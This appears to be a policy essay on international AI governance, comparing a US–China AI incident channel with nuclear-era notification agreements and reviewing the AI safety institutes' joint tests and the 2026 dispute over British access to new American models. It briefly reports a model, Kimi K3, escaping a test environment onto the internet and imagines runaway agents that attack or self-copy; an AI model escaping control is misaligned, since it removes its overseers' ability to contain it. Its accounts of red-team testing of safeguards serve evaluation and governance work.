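Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen that month. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but did not describe any, and the Chinese account referred to keeping AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*. The most specific result rests on the account of one American official, Bessent, who said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks included that promise.

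### The incident channel and the duty to report

The convention that governments adopted after Chernobyl also began with the simple idea that one country should warn another, but it went much further than the Chinese and American texts have so far.

| | Notification convention of 1986 | US–China channel, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Accidents at reactors and other listed nuclear facilities and activities | "AI incidents", without a published definition |
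| Trigger | A release, or a likely one, that may cross a border and matter for another country's safety | None published |
| Obligation | Notify "forthwith", then share facts that help others limit the harm | Set up the channel; no published duty to use it |
| Recipients | The IAEA and any country that may be affected | The other government |

A Chinese model could escape from a test in Shanghai and reach the open internet, as Kimi K3 did from a test environment in July 2026. The September texts do not specify whether Chinese officials would then have to tell Washington. The officials could report the escape through the channel, or they could decide that it was not an incident because it harmed nobody.

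Copying the 1986 trigger would not solve this. Crossing a border is a useful test for radioactive material, which has to travel through air or water to reach another country. But a model on the internet is in effect already in every country, so the same trigger might cover thousands of trivial events. The two governments would also need a test of severity, such as whether the model attacked someone or copied itself to computers its developer did not control.

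A better precedent may be an agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in September 1971. It required each to notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. Although the two countries were enemies and the agreement concerned their most secret weapons, it imposed a duty to notify and clearly defined when that duty applied. The security framing of AI therefore does not explain why the new channel has no such duty or clear trigger.

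A communication channel between rival governments can be useful even before either has a duty to use it. Neither leader was obliged to use the Moscow–Washington hotline, set up in 1963, but both used it during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967 to explain what their forces were doing. If an AI agent attacked an American hospital from a Chinese data centre, a quick message from the Chinese government might persuade American officials that it had not ordered the attack.

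### Narrow, secret and easily withdrawn

Critics can accept all of this history and still reply that such deals achieve little, because security agreements between rivals are usually narrow. The 1971 agreement did not help people who lived near badly built reactors, and an AI incident channel will not help people whom a hiring model treats unfairly. But these agreements often exist because they are narrow. For example, Washington could share a lock with Moscow because it did not have to share anything else.

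Secrecy is a more serious problem. The START commission met in private, but inspectors and satellites gave each side its own evidence. The AI channel has no published provision for inspection, so each government will depend on what the other chooses to report. Wasil and colleagues describe the same weakness in the Biological Weapons Convention, which relied on governments to report on themselves. The Soviet Union kept a weapons programme secret until defectors exposed it.

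A private channel between two governments also excludes other countries and independent experts. After Chernobyl, Swedish instruments and independent analysts revealed what the Soviet side had not disclosed. If a runaway AI agent disrupted banks in Brazil, the September texts would not require either government to notify Brazil, and no outside engineer would see the data. American allies might hear about the incident through the Network of institutes, but most countries are not members.

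Nuclear cooperation between China and the United States supports the complaint that such deals are easily withdrawn. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Pomper and Dalnoki-Veress wrote in *The Little Known Success Story of U.S.-China Nuclear Security Cooperation* that joint work on protecting nuclear material was continuing despite disputes over trade, the South China Sea and North Korea. The two governments had opened a training centre for this work outside Beijing in 2016. By 2026, strategic competition had "derailed official engagement" on the subject, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear dangers. Experts from both countries still met at the centre that July, but as private specialists.

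Safety agreements seem to last longer than security agreements. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, it remained a member of the notification convention and of the Convention on Nuclear Safety. The United States had already left the Open Skies Treaty, another security agreement, in 2020, and Russia left in 2021. The size of the concessions each agreement requires may explain the difference better than the word "safety" does. Letting an enemy inspect missile bases is a larger concession than answering questions about a power station, and a leader who wants to show anger will probably suspend the larger one. An AI channel that only carries warnings would require few concessions to maintain, though by the same reasoning either side could stop using it without losing much.

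The two governments could make this arrangement more durable by writing down what they must report. Bucknall and colleagues include a common definition of an AI incident among the low-risk protocols, and think it could help countries build compatible domestic reporting systems. American and Chinese regulators could then require their own companies to report the same kinds of event. If the leaders fell out and the channel closed, those rules could stay in force, and each government would at least know about the accidents in its own country.

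## What happened to cooperation among the institutes

The ten governments in the Network have kept working together since the renamings. They started with more trust and larger plans than China and the United States, which have only recently agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Most of the Network's joint work is on how to test AI models, and much less is on the results. The most serious strain came in September 2026, when the White House reportedly asked two American companies to withhold new models from the UK institute until American officials had examined them.

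### What the members promised in 2024

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes published its mission statement in November 2024, six months after governments at a summit in Seoul declared that they intended to cooperate on the science of AI safety. The members wanted to help governments and the public understand the risks of advanced AI, and to suggest ways to "minimize harm".

The institutes made few firm commitments. The words "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" qualify all four areas of planned work, as well as the sharing of results from members' domestic tests. If British testers found a dangerous fault in an unreleased model, they could keep it from their Japanese colleagues without breaking a promise. By contrast, the notification convention adopted after Chernobyl made some warnings compulsory.

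The Network's membership has not changed since 2024. China, India and every country in Latin America and the Middle East are outside it, and Kenya is the only African member. These gaps affect its testing. Singapore and Australia ran the tests of models in Mandarin in early 2025, and when the Network later tested AI agents in Hindi and Telugu, it had no Indian institute to help.

### Three joint tests

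The members ran three joint tests between October 2024 and July 2025.

| | Pilot, November 2024 | Languages, February 2025 | Agents, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Six, with names withheld; two of them acted as graders |
| Languages | 14 | 10 | 9 |
| Tasks | School mathematics, reading, questions in many languages | Harmful requests of five kinds | Fraud, leaks of private information, hacking puzzles |
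| Main result | Small differences in method changed the scores | Safeguards were slightly weaker outside English | Agents passed far fewer safety tests than chatbots had |

*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes the pilot, which the American, British and Singaporean institutes led. They gave the same model the same school mathematics problems. The American institute found that it answered 96.4% correctly, while Singapore's first result was 89.9%. The engineers compared their code and the model's answers, and traced the gap to differences in how their software picked out the final answer and how much they let the model write. The software may mark a question wrong, for example, if the model runs out of space just before solving it. After the engineers aligned their methods, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2%.

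The gap was wider on a reading test, where the model scored 82.7 with the American team and 73.3 with the British team. Both results were valid. The American team had spent more time improving its instructions to the model, so its score was closer to the model's best performance, while the British score showed how the model did with basic instructions. If the test had been about biological weapons, the two governments could have drawn different conclusions about the same model. The Network was trying to give testers a common measure, as physicists have for radiation.

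The language exercise was closer to a safety test. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how members translated more than 6,000 prompts, covering violent and non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to get round a model's instructions. Singapore ran the prompts through two models, and speakers of each language checked the answers. In every language, the share of acceptable answers was within about 10 to 15% of the English result. In some languages, including Cantonese and Kiswahili, a model would give a warning and then part of the harmful instructions. Such answers were hard for an automated grader to judge, so the testers concluded that they still needed people to check the results.

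In the agent exercise, Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks, and Britain led the work on cyber attacks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one agent passed about 46% of the fraud and leak tests on average and the other about 23%. In the earlier exercise, the best result for any category was about 99%. The low pass rates somewhat overstate the danger, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or by using its tools badly. In English, the agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks.

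The automated graders were unreliable here too. They disagreed with human graders in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the grader and the language, and were usually more lenient. One task for an agent was to move money out of stolen accounts, and the graders classified it as harmless.

The testers drew practical advice about test settings from the hacking puzzles. The UK AI Security Institute's online summary, *International joint testing exercise*, recommends checking that every puzzle is solvable, since agents had run into faults in the test environment on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. The testers also varied temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. One of the two models did worse as the temperature rose and the other did not, but the summary and the full report differ on which model did worse.

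### Who ran the tests, and who stopped

The members did not contribute equally. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined each institute's role in the three exercises and found that the institutes that led them also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya's staff translated, graded answers and wrote ten new fraud tasks for the agent exercise, but there is no record of them running a model. The grading tools in that exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so the people best placed to notice the mistakes had little control over the tools.

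Canada did not run a model in any of the exercises either, so wealth alone does not explain this. Adan and colleagues could not tell whether the two countries had chosen their roles. They recommend that each participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work. Otherwise an institute may take part for years and still be unable to test a model by itself.

The United States had helped lead the pilot but was absent by July 2025. Adan and colleagues count it as a participant in the language exercise, but the final report lists only the other nine members. The agent exercise still used the US center's version of a set of hacking puzzles. The European Union's AI Office partly filled the gap. According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), the office was one of three members that ran the cyber tests, and the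 Network published the results for a meeting in Vancouver.

The Network does not appear to have published another joint exercise in the sixteen months that followed. The timing does not establish whether the renaming of December 2025 was responsible. The earlier exercises were three and five months apart, so at that pace a fourth would have been due at about the time the name changed. Members have also worked together outside the Network, as when the British and American institutes tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026.

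### The Paris statement

Political cooperation had weakened before any institute changed its name. On 11 February 2025, at the end of an AI summit in Paris, about sixty countries, including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but Britain and the United States refused. The British government said the text lacked practical detail on international governance and did not adequately address national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation in his speech at the summit.

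Technical cooperation continued in the same city. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) presented the language exercise in Paris on 11 and 12 February, and names Britain, Singapore and Japan among the exercise's leaders. British officials were helping to run this test of AI safeguards when their ministers declined to sign an international statement about AI.

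Peter Kyle renamed the British institute three days after the refusal. The new name cannot have caused the refusal, but both may reflect the same policy, since ministers cited national security as a reason for each. China signed the statement that Britain and the United States refused to sign, which complicates the idea that those two countries are the natural defenders of cooperation on AI and China is the obstacle. However, signing a general statement takes much less commitment than sharing test results.

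### From safety to measurement

The Network's members agreed on its new name in San Diego in December 2025, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes the Network's purpose as building "shared scientific understanding" and recognised ways to measure what advanced AI can do.

The 2024 mission statement presents testing as a way to reduce the risks of AI, while the later press release presents measurement as a way to build public trust, so that more people adopt AI and businesses create jobs. The press release mentions safety only in the Network's old name, and it does not mention risk or harm. It also omits helping countries at every level of development, which was one of the four original areas of work. A press release is shorter than a mission statement, so these omissions do not prove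 that members had dropped the subjects.

The UK AI Security Institute's February 2026 post, *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, reports that members of the institutes' network agreed that tests should take account of different languages and cultures, since safeguards may work differently in each. They also agreed that evaluators should decide what a test is for before designing it, report how uncertain the results are, and describe the method well enough for others to repeat it. They had not settled whether every test should start from a theory of how a model's ability could lead to real harm, or how much to publish when a full account of a method might help someone reproduce a dangerous ability.

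The Network completed its first guide to good practice in 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guide is for independent evaluators and explains how to choose a benchmark, keep results comparable, draw out a model's full abilities, and record and debug a test. Much of this addresses problems the pilot revealed. The guide also builds on advice from NIST, so American work was still shaping the Network's methods a year after the US center dropped "safety" from its name.

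Canada's institute wrote a companion piece on what evaluators should share. It recommends being as open as possible about a test's purpose and method but withholding sensitive details, such as test questions on chemical weapons or successful ways around a model's safeguards. Publishing the questions could help an attacker or spoil the test.

The guide is arguably the Network's most useful product, and members finished it under the new name. It covers how to run a test but not when one government should warn another about the result.

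### Which findings the institutes might share

Before the Network produced any guidance, Thurnherr proposed rules for what the British and American institutes should tell the other members. These two institutes have the most to share, because the leading companies give them early access to models and they have more experience of testing. Sharing could save other institutes from repeating work and make it easier for governments to agree on standards. Similar standards give developers less reason to move to the most lenient country.

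Thurnherr asks two questions about each piece of information. Does it contain a company's secrets? And if it leaked, could it help someone build a more capable model or misuse an existing one? The answers sort the information into three groups:

| Share by default | Decide case by case | Hold back from the Network |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and risk standards | Early research results | Test results before a model's release |
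| Testing software | Detailed testing methods | Access to unreleased models |
| Definitions of an AI incident | Forecasts of what models will be able to do | Model weights and other company secrets |
| Lessons on running an institute | Test results after a model's release | Detailed reports of cyber attacks on AI companies |

The reasons for holding findings back are mostly practical. A secret shared among ten governments is more likely to leak than one shared between two. A leaked test result could show a rival which line of research is worth pursuing, and a leaked method for drawing out a dangerous ability could help a criminal do the same. Companies may also stop cooperating if their secrets spread. Thurnherr would still let the institutes share some sensitive findings privately with a trusted ally.

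Sharing also has less obvious drawbacks. If every institute used the same methods, they could all miss the same fault, so some duplication of work is useful. A shared research plan may also be harder to change once several governments have adopted it.

The proposal is sensible about leaks, but its rules would keep the results from most of the Network before a model's release, when governments most need to hear that it is dangerous. A short warning that gave the type and seriousness of a fault, without the method, would reduce the problem.

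Members of the Network have shared standards and software, and much of their joint testing used models that anyone could download. Early access to new American models depended on separate arrangements between the companies and the UK institute. Those arrangements came under pressure in 2026.

### Mythos 5.1 and the British testers

In July, CNBC reported that the Trump administration was choosing which organisations got access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, a choice the companies had previously made themselves. Constantin (2026) notes in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the report relied on two people familiar with the matter. An unnamed White House official denied that the government approves companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

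On 1 September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences with looser safeguards than usual, to approved partners only. The company said the model was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that it was working with the American government to widen access. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given the model to the UK institute before releasing it. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) describes this as the first time the company had bypassed the institute. When asked about it, the Cabinet Office said only that the institute was still working closely with companies, including Anthropic.

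OpenAI, by contrast, let the UK institute test the Astra model in the week of its release, at the start of September, even though the company rated the model's cyber abilities as "critical".

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK institute until the American government had tested them, which may explain Anthropic's decision. The Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) attributes Politico's report to two unnamed sources, a senior American official and another person familiar with the matter. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

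The senior official gave Politico two reasons for reviewing the models first (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The White House wanted to be sure that American systems were secure before companies shared them with partners, and it wanted to go first "because they're American companies". The official said that reviewing first was already its policy for every new frontier model.

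The security reason makes some sense. Defenders can use a model that is good at finding software faults to repair them, but only if they find the faults before attackers do. Each additional group with access makes a leak slightly more likely. Yet the UK institute works with British intelligence and had tested the original Mythos in April, so it was unlikely to pose a danger. Anthropic also released Mythos 5.1 to American customers before the British testers had seen it, so the request to wait meant that the testers missed the chance to find faults before release.

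The White House then reversed its decision, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October. A Reuters summary in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), noted that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately responded. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) attributes the reversal to private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, and includes Google DeepMind among the companies whose unreleased models the institute could test again.

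Press accounts often say the interruption lasted 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 more than three weeks before the Politico report, so the institute had been without that model for about 40 days when the Telegraph reported the reversal. The reversal allowed models to be shared again, but it does not show whether or when British staff tested Mythos 5.1.

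| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 went only to American organisations at first | Anthropic's own announcement |
| The UK institute had no access to it | Its director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this publicly |
| The White House asked two companies to wait for an American review | Two unnamed sources in Politico; an unnamed British official in Bloomberg |
| Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the request | An inference from the events; Anthropic declined to comment |
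| The White House withdrew the request | The Telegraph's report, with no immediate comment from the White House or the companies |

The request is fairly well supported, since sources in both governments described it. The evidence that it led Anthropic to hold back Mythos 5.1 is weaker. Later accounts often say it did, but the date of the request is not public, and Politico wrote only that the company appeared to have agreed. Anthropic could have decided on its own to start with American partners, particularly after export controls forced it to switch off two models in June.

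### What caused the strain

The new names are one of at least five possible causes of the strain between the institutes, and each leads to different predictions.

| Possible cause | What one would expect |
|---|---|
| The new names | Cooperation weakens after a renaming and stays weak while the name lasts |
| The change of American administration | Cooperation weakens from January 2025, whatever the institutes are called |
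| Models' growing cyber abilities | Restrictions begin when models become skilled attackers, and fall mainly on those models |
| Commercial interest | Companies avoid testers who could delay or embarrass a product, or governments favour their own industry |
| Testing that rests on goodwill | Access can stop suddenly and return just as suddenly, without any change in the law |

The name changes explain very little of what happened to cooperation. The UK institute went on testing new American models for about eighteen months after it became a "security" institute, and for over a year after the US center dropped "safety". The Network finished its first guide after it was renamed. The UK institute had the same name when it lost access as when the White House restored it in October. If anything, an administration worried about security should have found a security institute easier to trust. The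 best evidence that the names mattered is that the United States missed the agent exercise in July 2025, only weeks after renaming its center. But President Trump had been in office for six months by then, so the change of administration explains the absence at least as well.

A company's commercial interest is also a weak explanation for the events of September. Anthropic had given the institute its earlier models and had an obvious reason to want foreign customers for this one. The commercial interests of the United States as a whole are a better explanation. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) mentions fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers, and the senior official's remark about American companies sounds like a claim of ownership. American firms would also benefit from repairing their software before foreign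 competitors could. However, no official is known to have given a commercial reason, and a government protecting a valuable advantage would probably not have given it up after a few weeks of lobbying.

The change of administration explains more. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) reports that Trump had objected to "globalist" organisations interfering in the development of American models. Within a month of taking office, his government refused to sign the Paris statement, and by that summer American testers had left the joint exercises. But the United States stayed in the Network and tested a Chinese model with Britain in July 2026, and companies gave the UK institute their models throughout the first nineteen months of Trump's presidency. His views on international bodies help explain why the White House put its own review first,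 but not why it did so in September 2026.

The models' cyber abilities explain the timing better. Those abilities rose sharply with the original Mythos in April 2026. The classified cyber tests and the export controls followed in June, and in September Politico reported the request about British testers, for which the stated reason was the security of American systems. Astra fits this explanation poorly, because the UK institute tested it even though its developer rated it as a serious cyber danger. American officials may already have finished reviewing it, or the White House may not yet have made its request. The reversal also fits poorly, since the models were no less dangerous in October.

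The UK institute's reliance on goodwill helps to explain both the interruption of its access and the reversal. The institute had no legal right to Mythos 5.1, so Anthropic broke no British law by withholding the model, and the White House did not need to issue an order. A request was apparently enough to interrupt access, and a second decision reversed that. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) concludes that the institute can no longer take its access for granted. The institute had relied on goodwill since 2023, mostly with success, so this weakness made the interruption possible but did not cause it.

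A combination of three causes best fits the record. More capable models gave the White House a reason to restrict access, an administration suspicious of international bodies applied the restriction to a close ally, and a request was enough to do this because the arrangement was voluntary. The American absence from the Network's joint tests began before models had reached this level of cyber ability, and the change of administration is the most likely explanation for it.

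The security explanation will look stronger if, from now on, the White House delays British access only to the models most capable of cyberattacks. If it delays access to a model with modest cyber abilities, commercial or political motives will look more important.

Britain has little influence over the models' abilities or American politics, but it could change the voluntary arrangement. However, a legal duty to submit models would force an American company to choose between British law and a White House request. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute should also become less dependent on early access, for instance by helping British firms learn to test AI or by developing ways to verify what AI agents have done. They think it could act as an honest broker in technical work between the two leading AI powers because it belongs to neither. That would be harder if one of those powers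 could still decide which models the institute can see.
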